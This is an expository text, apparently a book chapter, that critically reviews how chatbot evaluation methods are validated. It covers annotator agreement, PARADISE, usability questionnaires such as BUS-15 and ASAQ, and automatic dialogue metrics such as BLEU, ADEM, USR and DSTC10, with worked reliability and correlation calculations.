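Annotators can reach agreement in ways that do not show that the guideline works. Krippendorff's rules call for at least three annotators who work independently from fixed written instructions. Researchers break these rules when they let annotators discuss difficult items, settle labels by majority vote before calculating agreement, or add rules to the guideline as problems arise. Long-standing colleagues may agree because they know the study's purpose, regardless of the instructions. James adds that tight deadlines can push annotators towards superficial judgements, which may also raise agreement.

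Low agreement can come from carelessness, an unclear guideline or real differences of view about the conversation. To find out whether annotators are measuring the right thing, a researcher needs evidence from outside the annotation task, such as customers' own reports of whether they felt understood.

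## User satisfaction as a criterion: PARADISE and later questionnaires

By the mid-1990s, researchers evaluated spoken chatbots by counting completed tasks, turns, inappropriate replies and corrections, but they had no principled way to choose between two chatbots when each did better on different measures. Danieli and Gerbino faced this problem in 1995 with two chatbots that gave train times in Italy. Chatbot A asked users to confirm what it had heard, while Chatbot B included the details in its next question and relied on users to correct any errors. A completed more enquiries, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the results did not show whether the extra success was worth the extra time.

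In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed to settle such questions by asking users how satisfied they were. Their method estimates how strongly each measure is associated with satisfaction, then combines the measures into one performance score, weighting each by the strength of that association.

### From a train enquiry to a performance score

The evaluator first lists the information that the user and the chatbot must exchange, without specifying how. Walker and colleagues call this list an attribute-value matrix. The table shows their matrix for a simplified train enquiry, with the correct values for a user who wants an evening train from Turin to Milan.

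| Attribute | Possible values | Who needs to learn it | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milan, Rome, Turin, Trento | Chatbot | Turin |
| Arrival city | Milan, Rome, Turin, Trento | Chatbot | Milan |
| Time of day | Morning, evening | Chatbot | Evening |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | User | 8 pm |

If both sides end up with these values, the conversation is a complete success, however long it took. A misunderstanding lowers the success score only if nobody corrects it.

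To score success over many conversations, the evaluator calculates kappa, the coefficient of agreement corrected for chance, between the values exchanged and the correct ones. Walker and colleagues chose kappa so that they could compare tasks of different difficulty, since a chatbot is more likely to guess the right time of day than the right city. They illustrated the calculation with invented results for 100 conversations with each chatbot, or 400 values each. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each value in the answer key:

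P(E) = Σ(tᵢ/T)² = 0.079

Here tᵢ is the number of times value i is the correct one, and T is 400. Chatbot A conveyed 318 values correctly, so P(A) is 0.795 and kappa is 0.777. Chatbot B conveyed 236 correctly, which gives a P(A) of 0.59 and a kappa of 0.555.

P(E) is so low because the calculation puts all 14 values in one table, as if a chatbot might guess "evening" when it needs a city. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates kappa when such mix-ups are rare, and suggest calculating kappa separately for each attribute and averaging the results. With their figures, that gives about 0.70 for A and 0.41 for B. A still scores higher, but evaluators comparing kappa across tasks would have to calculate it the same way each time.

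The evaluator also records costs, meaning anything in the conversation that users would presumably want less of. In the example conversations, A takes 23 utterances, ten of which repair misunderstandings. B takes ten utterances, and its only repair is a sentence in which the user corrects the departure city and also asks to leave in the evening. Since half of that sentence moves the enquiry forward, it counts as 0.5 of a repair.

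Kappa, utterances and repairs are on different scales, so the evaluator converts each to a z-score, N(x), by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Performance is then

performance = w₀N(κ) − w₁N(c₁) − w₂N(c₂) − …

where each c is a cost. Multiple linear regression supplies the weights, by finding the combination of measures that best predicts users' satisfaction ratings.

Walker and colleagues demonstrated this step with invented data for 16 users, eight for each chatbot. The number of utterances correlated at 0.91 with the number of repairs and added almost nothing to the prediction, so they left it out. The result was

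performance = 0.40N(κ) − 0.78N(repairs)

Both example conversations conveyed every value correctly, but A's scores 0.83 and B's 1.43 because B's needed fewer repairs. Over all 16 users, A averages −0.44 and B 0.44, which reverses their ranking by kappa. The difference is not significant (p < .07). The equation accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in satisfaction, but the satisfaction ratings were made up, so this figure is not evidence about real users.

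Once evaluators have the weights, they can use the equation to predict satisfaction with new conversations without a survey. They can also score part of a conversation, such as the exchange in which the chatbot corrects the departure city. This assumes that the same factors affect satisfaction in the part as in the whole conversation, which Walker and colleagues thought researchers should test. Walker and colleagues also warned against applying the weights to other chatbots or tasks.

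### PARADISE with real users

Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, applied PARADISE to TOOT, a telephone chatbot that looked up American train times. Twenty summer employees at AT&T, all new to such systems, each did four tasks, which produced 80 conversations. Ten of the employees could say "change strategy" when TOOT kept misunderstanding them, to make it ask narrower questions or confirm what it had heard. The other ten had to keep the strategy TOOT started with.

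After each call, users wrote down the train times they had been given and answered eight questions, including whether TOOT was easy to understand, whether it understood them, whether it was slow to reply, and whether they would use it regularly. Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, and the satisfaction score was the sum, from 8 to 40. Users who could change the strategy completed 80 per cent of their tasks and had an average satisfaction score of 31.6, compared with 55 per cent and 26.7 for the others.

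The regression gave

satisfaction = 0.45N(speech recognition) + 0.33N(task success) − 0.14N(elapsed time)

and accounted for 55 per cent of the variance. Developers often assumed that efficiency was central to performance, but elapsed time had the smallest weight of the three. Litman and Pan reported that task success and the quality of the dialogue had also been the best predictors in their earlier studies with PARADISE.

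A model that explains 55 per cent of the variance in satisfaction makes predictions that correlate with it at 0.74. Some of the remaining 45 per cent may be noise in the survey, which no predictor can explain. If the survey's reliability were 0.80, for example, perfect predictors could explain only 80 per cent. The model would probably explain less than 55 per cent in new calls, because Litman and Pan used a stepwise procedure, which selects whichever measures work best in the data at hand, and they had ten candidates for only 80 conversations.

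The weights also depend on who called and which version they used. Because the measures are in standard deviations, a measure that hardly varies in a sample will have little weight, even if it matters a great deal to users. TOOT's average recognition score ranged from 58 per cent in one version to 88 per cent in another, enough variation to affect satisfaction considerably. If TOOT had understood nearly everybody, the weight would probably have been much smaller, though being misheard would have annoyed users just as much.

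### Surveys without validation

PARADISE weights its other measures by how well they predict user satisfaction, so its results can be no more valid than the satisfaction survey. One of the eight questions in the TOOT survey is whether the system understood what the user said. Better speech recognition will almost by definition raise the score on that question, and so raise the satisfaction total that recognition is supposed to predict. Another question is whether it was easy to find the right schedule, which overlaps with task success. A survey with different questions could have produced different weights from the same calls.

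Users may also be satisfied for the wrong reasons. Someone who notes down the wrong departure time without realising it may give the chatbot full marks. If enough users do this, task success will correlate only weakly with satisfaction and get a low weight in the regression, even though the error will make these users miss their trains. An evaluator could replace satisfaction with another criterion, such as sales or a health outcome, and use the same regression method.

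Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, considered it a serious gap that researchers had fairly well-established objective techniques for evaluating speech systems but had not validated the subjective ones. In *Subjective assessment of speech-system interface usability* (2001), they argued that users' reactions might predict a system's real-world success better than its efficiency or effectiveness. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, explicitly criticized PARADISE and similar schemes, describing their subjective measures as mostly ad hoc and rarely validated.

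In a more systematic study, *Identifying salient usability attributes for automated telephone services*, Love, Dutton and colleagues (1994) had already analysed the structure of a questionnaire on these services and found five groups of related answers, which accounted for 74 per cent of the variance. Hone and Graham developed SASSI as a questionnaire for speech systems in general, but Hone (2014), in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, was still calling on researchers to refine its questions and share enough data to establish whether it was valid and reliable.

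### Building a questionnaire

Questionnaire developers usually start with a large pool of questions and use data to reduce it. Borsci, Malizia and colleagues (2021) did this for customer-service chatbots in *The Chatbot Usability Scale*. They revised an existing list of 38 qualities of a good chatbot after a literature review, which left 27 that a user could notice. Twenty-nine designers and users rated the importance of each, and 17 were kept. The researchers then added some qualities and restored others, and focus groups with 16 people helped reduce the list to 14. Each quality had three statements, such as "The chatbot was able to keep track of context", for a total of 42. Users rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

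These decisions, made before any statistical analysis, determine much of what "satisfaction" means. Borsci and colleagues removed enjoyment and personality because participants thought them unimportant, perhaps because people deal with customer-service chatbots only briefly. They removed ease of use because 15 of the 16 people in the focus groups found it too vague. Different participants might have chosen differently. Of the 29 people who rated the qualities, 27 were men, and the focus group participants averaged 22 years old. The researchers postponed questions about users with disabilities because they could not recruit any.

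Next, 96 volunteers each looked up information with five of ten chatbots and rated them on the 42 statements. This produced 385 usable questionnaires for *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of unobserved factors that could explain the correlations between many answers. In the simplest version, each answer depends on one factor plus an error of its own:

answer to statement j = λⱼ × factor + errorⱼ

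With standardised answers, the loading λⱼ is the correlation between the statement and the factor. Two statements that share a factor should correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to look for a structure, and confirmatory factor analysis to test one they have specified in advance, by comparing the correlations it implies with those in the data. With either method, they choose a factor's name by reading the statements that load on it.

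Borsci and colleagues found five factors, which they named perceived access to the chatbot, quality of its functions, quality of the conversation and information, privacy, and response time. They then cut the 42 statements to 15, producing the BUS-15. Privacy and response time have only one statement each in the shorter version.

### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

To decide which statements to remove, Borsci and colleagues relied mainly on Cronbach's alpha, the coefficient of internal consistency. For J statements with equal variances and an average correlation of r̄ between them, it equals

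α = J r̄ / (1 + (J − 1) r̄)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula with statements in place of annotators, so alpha rises with both the number of statements and their correlation. The BUS-15 had an alpha of 0.87, which corresponds to an average correlation between statements of about 0.31. Two statements would have to correlate at 0.77 to reach the same alpha.

Alpha can also rise as a questionnaire covers less of its construct. The factor for access to the chatbot began with eight statements and an alpha of 0.77. Borsci and colleagues kept only "The chatbot function was easily detectable" and "It was easy to find the chatbot", and alpha rose to 0.87. These two statements are so similar that most people will give them nearly the same rating. The dropped statements included one about having to reword a request several times before the chatbot could help and one about having to take special care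 over phrasing. A customer who had to ask three times to return a pair of shoes could have reported that problem directly in the original 42 statements, but the BUS-15 has only more general statements about whether the chatbot understood.

Borsci and colleagues considered both alpha and whether the remaining statements made sense together, and alpha fell for two of the other factors as they shortened them. But alpha is calculated only from the statements that remain, so it cannot show that something important is missing. It also comes from a single sitting, and a user who marks every statement down because of a bad mood will give answers that are consistent with one another.

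### Retests and established scales

Asking the same people again can show whether scores are stable over time. To test the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ), its designers chose three chatbots they considered good, average and poor. Twenty-six people used all three and completed the questionnaire for each, then repeated the process about two weeks later, completing 156 questionnaires in total. Scores for the same chatbot correlated at more than 0.7 between the two rounds, and the three chatbots' scores differed significantly.

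The correlation suggests reasonable stability, but people used the chatbots again before answering, so some of the changes in their scores may reflect a different conversation or more practice. The questionnaire could therefore be more reliable than the correlation implies. The comparison between chatbots was a fairly easy test because the designers had deliberately chosen chatbots of different quality. A company deciding between two versions of one chatbot needs a questionnaire that can detect much smaller differences.

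A factor analysis suggested that the CUQ measures personality, user experience, error handling and onboarding (how the chatbot introduces itself and its abilities). Borsci and colleagues removed personality, among other qualities, from their questionnaire. A charming but unhelpful chatbot can therefore score differently on two chatbot usability questionnaires, even if both are reliable.

Researchers can also compare a new questionnaire with an established one, as Borsci and colleagues did with the BUS-15 and UMUX-LITE, a two-statement scale for general software usability. The correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.82, depending on the chatbot. This is useful convergent evidence, but the test was not very demanding, because the same people filled in both questionnaires right after the same conversation, and a generally good or bad impression could have influenced both. The factors for access, privacy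 and response time often correlated only weakly with UMUX-LITE, or not at all. Borsci and colleagues took this as a sign that the BUS-15 captured things that older scales missed. They may be right, but a comparison with UMUX-LITE cannot show whether the privacy statement measures privacy well.

The BUS-15's developers called for more testing before anyone used it off the shelf. For *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022) collected 1,292 questionnaires in four languages from 209 people, who each rated between five and ten of 26 chatbots. They removed the four statements with the weakest loadings, leaving the BUS-11. Its alpha was 0.89, and its rank correlation with UMUX-LITE was 0.68. Older participants gave significantly lower ratings, so a chatbot with older customers could score worse than an equally good one with younger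 customers.

Later adaptations produced similar results. *Ciao AI* (Borsci, Prati and colleagues, 2023) reported an alpha of 0.92 for the Italian version and a rank correlation of 0.67 with UMUX-LITE. *Unleashing the potential of Turkish chatbots* (Baz Aktaş and Şişman, 2025) found the same five factors in Turkish.

### A questionnaire for every kind of agent

Researchers who study artificial social agents, such as chatbots, virtual characters and social robots, have tended to write a new questionnaire for each study. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six years of papers from one conference and found 81 studies that used 89 questionnaires. Three-quarters of the questionnaires appeared in only one paper. Across the studies, researchers claimed to measure 189 constructs, many of which seemed to be the same thing under different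 names, such as "friendship", "bonding" and "feeling of closeness".

More than 100 researchers helped produce a common questionnaire. Groups of them sorted the 189 constructs, and a panel merged these into 19, including usability, trust, coherence and enjoyability. They wrote 431 statements and reduced them to 90. As one check on content validity, they showed experts a construct with two statements meant for it and two meant for others, and asked which belonged. On average, experts recognised 95 per cent of the intended statements and wrongly accepted 12 per cent of the others. A short version of the questionnaire has 24 statements.

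For the main tests, 1,066 people recruited online each watched a 30-second video of someone else interacting with one of 29 agents and rated the interaction. The agents included robots, chatbots and a fish. Alpha for the scales ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 and averaged 0.72. The proposed structure fitted the second half of the data well. Because that half came from new people and new agents, this is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose the statements. However, the researchers tested groups of related constructs separately because a single model of all the constructs was too complex to estimate.

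The videos made it practical to include so many agents, but the viewers did not talk to the agents themselves. They had to guess whether the person on screen trusted the agent, as an annotator guesses a customer's satisfaction from a transcript. Thirty seconds is also very little time to judge some of the constructs. Before the study, three experts predicted whether each agent would score low, medium or high. For most constructs, Fitrianie and colleagues could correlate these predictions with the agents' average ratings. The correlation was 0.92 for human-like appearance, 0.32 for trust and 0.10 for coherence, and the median across these constructs was 0.50.

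Fitrianie and colleagues call this predictive validity, but it is closer to convergent evidence because the experts predicted how other people would answer, not what users would later do. Viewers can see immediately whether a robot looks human, but will struggle to judge from a short clip whether its behaviour is coherent. The low correlation for coherence could be due to the experts, the clips or the questionnaire.

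### Ranking people and ranking chatbots

Psychologists developed most of these methods to compare people. In *The Designometricon*, Schmettow (2026) describes reviewing a paper about a questionnaire on the ergonomics of school chairs. The researchers had followed the usual procedure with many participants, but all of them had sat on the same chair. Such data can show which people are easily satisfied with a chair, but not whether the questionnaire would distinguish a good chair from a bad one.

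The same problem can affect chatbot questionnaires, even when researchers test several chatbots. A satisfaction score depends partly on the chatbot and partly on how easily the user is satisfied. If everyone rates every chatbot, a researcher can average each person's ratings over all the chatbots and ask how reliably the questionnaire ranks people. The researcher can also average each chatbot's ratings over all the people and ask how reliably it ranks chatbots. For a single statement, the two reliabilities are

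over people: var(people) / (var(people) + var(error)/number of chatbots)

over chatbots: var(chatbots) / (var(chatbots) + var(error)/number of people)

The variance that counts as real is different in each case, so one reliability says little about the other.

*The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies* illustrates this with a simulation in which 20 people rate 20 website designs on four statements about how "cool" they are. The variance between people in how readily they call something cool is 0.04, while the variance between designs is only 0.0004. Each answer also has an error variance of 0.25, which falls to 0.0125 when 20 ratings are averaged. That is well below the variance between people but about 30 times the variance between designs. Alpha was 0.92 over people and 0.07 over designs. A researcher who reported only the alpha over people would seem to have an excellent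 questionnaire for choosing a website, although its ranking of these designs would be almost random.

The simulation was deliberately extreme. The same work analysed eight existing scales, which people had used to rate websites or robot faces, and all eight had a higher alpha over designs than over people. For a beauty scale, alpha was 0.97 over designs and 0.57 over people. None of these scales was for chatbots, and people had seen each picture for no more than two seconds. Still, the results show that reliability calculated over people can understate, as well as overstate, how reliably a questionnaire compares designs.

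The evidence for the BUS-11 is mixed. When Borsci and colleagues averaged the 2022 ratings by chatbot, the five-factor structure fitted poorly. The RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, was 0.27, and their target was below 0.07. *Evaluating the Chatbot Usability Scale*, a student thesis at the University of Twente, confirmed the five factors across 137 people but not across 22 chatbots. A 2024 re-analysis of the BUS-11, with 3,186 observations of 44 chatbots, examined the same problem, that a scale may rank people reliably but chatbots poorly.

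The total score may still rank chatbots well even if the model fits poorly across them. Factor analysis needs a large sample, and 22 or 26 chatbots are very few for a model with 11 statements and five factors. The total can also separate good chatbots from bad ones even if the statements do not group into the expected factors. In the 2022 data, most chatbots' scores differed significantly from the score of the chatbot Borsci and colleagues used for comparison. The case for reporting separate scores, such as for conversation quality and access, is weaker because the evidence that these are distinct comes mainly from differences between people.

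Generous users, like generous annotators, can distort a comparison when each chatbot has different users, unless there are enough of them for generous and strict users to balance out. The TOOT study had 80 conversations, but only ten people used each version, so a handful of generous users in one group could account for much of the five-point difference in satisfaction. Their generosity would also add to the variance that PARADISE leaves unexplained, because speech recognition, task success and elapsed time do not measure how easily a user is pleased.

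## Automatic metrics tested against human ratings, from 2016

PARADISE requires users who rate their conversations, and usually a task that the chatbot either completes or fails. By the mid-2010s, many researchers were building chatbots without user ratings or a set task. They trained neural networks on large collections of online conversations to produce a plausible next reply, and they wanted to compare many versions without paying people to read each version's output.

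Researchers in machine translation already had a cheap substitute for human judges in BLEU, a 2002 metric that compares a machine's translation with a person's. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) notes that in BLEU's original test, its scores for five translation systems correlated at 0.99 with human judgements. Translation researchers later added METEOR, and researchers in automatic summarisation had ROUGE. Dialogue researchers could borrow all three with little extra work, because a collection of conversations already contains people's real replies, which can serve as the references.

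BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n words. The precision Pₙ is the share of the chatbot's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU-N is the geometric mean of the precisions from P₁ to P_N, multiplied by a penalty b if the reply is shorter than the reference:

BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the reference is "You can return the shoes at any store" and a chatbot writes "You can return them at any store". Six of the reply's seven words and four of its six word pairs occur in the reference, and the score is multiplied by 0.87 because the reply is one word shorter than the reference. Its BLEU-2 score is therefore 0.87 × √(6/7 × 4/6), or 0.66. The reply "You can not return the shoes at any store" scores higher, at 0.82, although it means the opposite of the reference.

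METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and its score depends partly on how much of the reference the reply covers. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three metrics are based on the assumption that a good reply resembles the reference. That is reasonable for translation, where the original sentence limits the range of good translations, but a conversation can continue in many ways.

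Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of two friends planning their evening. One suggests going to the cinema. In the reference reply, the other refuses and asks to do something active. A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as sensible but shares no words with that reference, so it gets a BLEU score of 0.

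### The test on Twitter and Ubuntu

Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using casual conversations from Twitter and technical ones from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people ask for help with the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each source and collected five possible replies to each conversation. A person wrote one reply, and another was a random utterance from elsewhere in the data. The other three came from chatbots: one that looked up an existing reply by matching keywords, one that used a neural network to choose an existing reply, and one, called HRED, that composed a new reply.

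Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated all 100 replies from each source on a scale of 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). Liu and colleagues excluded two volunteers who rarely agreed with the others, then calculated Spearman correlations between the ratings and each metric.

| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
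| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |

None of the correlations on Ubuntu was significant. Noisy ratings cannot explain this. Liu and colleagues randomly divided the judges into two groups, and the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both sources. A perfect metric could therefore have reached a correlation of about 0.97 with the ratings, according to the attenuation formula.

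The correlation for BLEU-4, a version that researchers often reported, is particularly hard to defend. Only four replies shared enough with the reference to score above one billionth. The correlation came from smoothing, in which the software adds a small constant to avoid scores of zero. This made BLEU-4 a noisier copy of BLEU-2.

Even the 0.36 correlation for BLEU-2 was too high. A year later, Lowe and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, found that each utterance in the data began with a marker showing who was speaking, and that BLEU had been counting matches between these markers. Without them, BLEU-2's correlation fell to 0.065, and none of the word-overlap metrics correlated significantly with the ratings.

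### Clear differences between chatbots

The embedding average in the table is meant to compare meanings instead of words. Software gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The metric averages the embeddings of all the words in a reply, does the same for the reference, and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction (their cosine similarity).

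On the full Ubuntu data, one embedding metric gave HRED an average of 0.58 and a simpler neural network 0.13, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of only ±0.003. Two other embedding metrics also separated the two chatbots clearly. These differences were not good evidence that the metrics measured quality, because on single Ubuntu replies none of the three correlated significantly with human ratings, and on Twitter the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.23.

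The narrow intervals show that the averages are reliable, but not what makes them differ. Liu and colleagues thought the metrics might be measuring whether a reply was on the same topic as the reference. They compared the metrics with ratings of single replies, not with people's ranking of the chatbots, so the embedding metrics could still have ranked the chatbots correctly, but clear differences between the averages are not evidence that they did.

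Researchers kept using these metrics. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), a survey of evaluation methods, found that similarity to a human reply was still the most common kind of automatic measure. Liu and colleagues had suggested that BLEU might work better in narrow tasks, where the content of the reply is already set and the chatbot only has to phrase it. Researchers report BLEU as a measure of fluency on MultiWOZ, a popular benchmark for such chatbots that consists of conversations about trains, hotels and restaurants.

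Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, re-examined 13 chatbots tested on MultiWOZ. Before calculating BLEU, the teams had replaced names, addresses and prices with placeholders in five different ways. When Nekvinda and Dušek changed only the placeholder style in the references, a chatbot called HDNO beat one called UniConv by 19.4 to 17.9 with one style and lost by 18.1 to 18.8 with another. The published BLEU scores could not be compared because the teams had not scored identical text.

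### ADEM, a metric trained on ratings

Liu and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human ratings, and Lowe and colleagues built one called ADEM. Crowdworkers rated 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations from 1 to 5. The replies came from the three chatbots used in the 2016 study and from people, who wrote new ones separate from the references.

ADEM turns the conversation so far, the reference and the chatbot's reply into three vectors, c, r and y, and calculates

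score = (cᵀMy + rᵀNy − α)/β

M and N are matrices that ADEM learns from the ratings, and α and β are constants that put the initial scores in the right range. The first term raises the score of a reply that fits the conversation, so ADEM can give a high score to a good reply that differs from the reference. Lowe and colleagues trained the part that produces the vectors on a different task, predicting the next utterance, because they had too few ratings to train the whole model. Because people tended to rate shorter replies higher, Lowe and colleagues also balanced the training examples by length to prevent ADEM from scoring replies by their length.

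ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on 616 replies to conversations it had not seen in training, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2 and 0.10 for ROUGE. However, ADEM had trained on replies from all four sources in the test, and a developer needs to score new chatbots. Lowe and colleagues therefore trained it on three sources and tested it on the fourth. The correlation averaged 0.15 and was 0.03 for one chatbot. The narrower range of quality within a single source probably explains part of the drop, but the result only weakly supports their conclusion that ADEM can often generalise.

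In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tried to get misleading scores from the metric by altering Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. ADEM gave the original replies an average score of 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The average was still 2.75 when the words were in reverse order, and 3.03 when the reply just repeated the conversation so far. The reply "fantastic! how are you?", used in every conversation regardless of topic, scored higher than the real reply in 87 per cent of them.

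Sai and colleagues then searched a database of 470,000 tweets for replies with high ADEM scores. The top-scoring reply for each conversation had an average ADEM score of 3.93, well above that of the genuine replies. People rated a sample of 250 of these top-scoring replies 1.9 on average.

Part of the problem comes from the formula. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in y, the reply's vector. If two very different replies both deserve a high score, any reply whose vector lies between theirs must also get one, however bad it is. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed why the scores bunch around 2.75. They trained ADEM to minimise squared error, which heavily penalises a wrong extreme score, so it learned to predict scores near the average.

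ADEM could fail in these ways and still reach a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, because the original test included no replies with reversed words and none found by searching for high scores. A correlation is evidence for a metric only on replies like those in the sample. This limit matters most when developers use a metric to improve a chatbot, since the process rewards any reply that the metric overrates. A chatbot trained to raise its ADEM score, for example, would have learned to answer everything with "fantastic! how are you?"

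### Metrics without a reference

Another response was to score replies without a reference reply. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) describes this as a way to handle the "one-to-many" nature of dialogue, where one message has many good replies. Large language models made it possible because they had learned from huge amounts of text which sentences tend to follow others.

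In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) combined several scores from the language model RoBERTa, including how predictable a reply's words are and how well the reply fits the conversation. They trained these parts without human ratings. They also showed how easily a reference-based metric can fail. A "chatbot" that always replied with a full stop, a comma and eight of the most common English words scored 25.6 on F-1, a measure of word overlap, while a neural network scored 22.0.

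To test USR, dialogue researchers rated 360 replies from Topical-Chat and 300 from PersonaChat, two collections of conversations. USR's correlation with the ratings was 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.48 on PersonaChat, much better than word overlap. Individual raters' scores for overall quality on Topical-Chat correlated at 0.72, so the average of three raters had a reliability of about 0.89. A perfect metric could therefore have reached a correlation of 0.94, far above USR's. The raters also gave newly written human replies an average of 4.80 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for the original human replies that other metrics use as references.

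In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) based their next metric, FED, on a language model trained on Reddit conversations. FED adds a possible next message from the user, such as "That is really interesting!", and calculates how likely the model is to produce it. If the message is likely, the chatbot's reply counts as interesting. FED uses different messages to measure 18 qualities in all, some of single replies and others of whole conversations.

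Mehri and Eskenazi reported moderate to strong correlations between FED and human ratings of 124 conversations. They also reported high agreement between the five annotators, with correlations around 0.8 for most qualities, but their data cleaning inflated this agreement. For each question, they removed the rating furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away. Unless all five ratings are identical, the furthest is always further away than that, so the rule removed a dissenting rating whenever the annotators disagreed.

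The ratings also depended on whether annotators judged single replies or whole conversations. They rated single replies by Google's chatbot Meena higher than those by people (4.19 to 3.85 out of 5), but rated people higher for whole conversations (4.60 to 4.11).

### Single replies and whole chatbots

ADEM's correlation with human ratings was about 0.43 for single replies and rose to 0.95 when Lowe and colleagues compared the average scores of the four sources of replies. USR's correlations rose from 0.42 and 0.48 on its two collections to 1.0 on both. Averaging can account for much of these increases.

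Suppose a fifth of the variance in both the metric and the human ratings comes from differences between chatbots, and the rest from differences between replies by the same chatbot. The metric matches people's view of the chatbots perfectly, but among replies by any one chatbot it correlates with the ratings at only 0.25. The correlation over all replies is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40

If an evaluator averages 100 replies per chatbot, the variation between replies shrinks to a hundredth, and the correlation becomes

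(0.2 + 0.2/100) / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 0.97

The system-level correlation can also be the lower of the two. A metric might score each chatbot's better replies above its worse ones but overrate one chatbot's replies because of their style, and so rank the chatbots wrongly.

A high system-level correlation is convincing only if it covers enough chatbots. ADEM's correlation of 0.95 is based on four. Four chatbots can be ranked in 24 ways, so a metric that scored them at random would rank them correctly one time in 24. The usual approximation gives the correlation a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.09 to above 0.99.

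USR ranked six sources of replies on Topical-Chat and five on PersonaChat, which makes a perfect order by chance much less likely. But two sources in each set were human and far better than the rest, so part of the ranking was easy. The four chatbots on Topical-Chat were one neural network with different settings, and three of them had average human ratings of 2.40, 2.39 and 2.29 from 60 replies each. Another 60 conversations could easily have changed their order, so USR's perfect match with it must be partly luck.

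Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, ranked ten chatbots, which is more than usual but still few. Rankings by two halves of the human judges correlated at 0.87. Even when averaged for each chatbot, word-overlap scores did not correlate significantly with the human ranking: the correlations were −0.36 for BLEU-1, 0.09 for BLEU-2, 0.07 for METEOR and 0.35 for ROUGE-L.

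Sato and colleagues proposed testing whether a chatbot can pick the right reply from four options, where the wrong options share important words with the right one. The test's ranking of ten chatbots correlated with the human ranking at 0.48, which they considered better than the existing metrics. But with ten chatbots, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and 0.48 is not clearly different from ROUGE-L's 0.35. They also built 100 versions of the test with randomly chosen wrong options. The correlations for the same ten chatbots ranged from 0.06 to 0.67, so a researcher who had built only one version could have reported almost any value in that range.

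### The DSTC10 shared task

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compares 23 metrics on ten datasets. In the same year, the organisers of the tenth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC10) invited teams to submit new metrics. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. Nine teams could develop their metrics on 14 public datasets with human ratings, but could not train directly on such ratings. The organisers then tested the metrics on five datasets that the teams had not seen.

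Annotators agreed far more on some of the public datasets than on others. The correlation between annotators was 0.84 for relevance in one dataset, 0.38 for the coherence of replies in another, and only 0.30 for whether replies in PersonaChat were understandable. Other datasets use kappa or Krippendorff's alpha instead, which makes agreement hard to compare across datasets.

The ceiling on a metric's correlation depends on both these differences and the number of annotators. If the figures are correlations between single annotators, the dataset with 0.38 has a ceiling of about 0.92, because eight to ten people rated each reply. With three annotators, the ceiling is about 0.75 for "understandable" and 0.97 for the dataset with 0.84. A correlation of 0.50 would be two-thirds of the 0.75 ceiling but only about half of the 0.97 ceiling. The organisers averaged the correlations without adjusting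 for these ceilings.

On the public datasets, Team 7 had the highest average correlation, 0.52, and the next best team had 0.39. On the hidden datasets, Team 7 fell to 0.02, and Team 5 won with 0.30, compared with 0.18 for the organisers' baseline metric. Zhang and colleagues had expected all the scores to fall because the hidden data were different, but they called the size of Team 7's drop surprising and did not explain it. Nobody could have seen the problem from the public results. The winning correlation of 0.30 was so low that noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain most of its shortfall from a perfect correlation.

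### Similarity metrics in 2025 and 2026

Many evaluators now prompt a language model to do the scoring, but the older metrics remain in use. *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and testing chatbots, includes embedding similarity, along with measures such as readability and average turn length.

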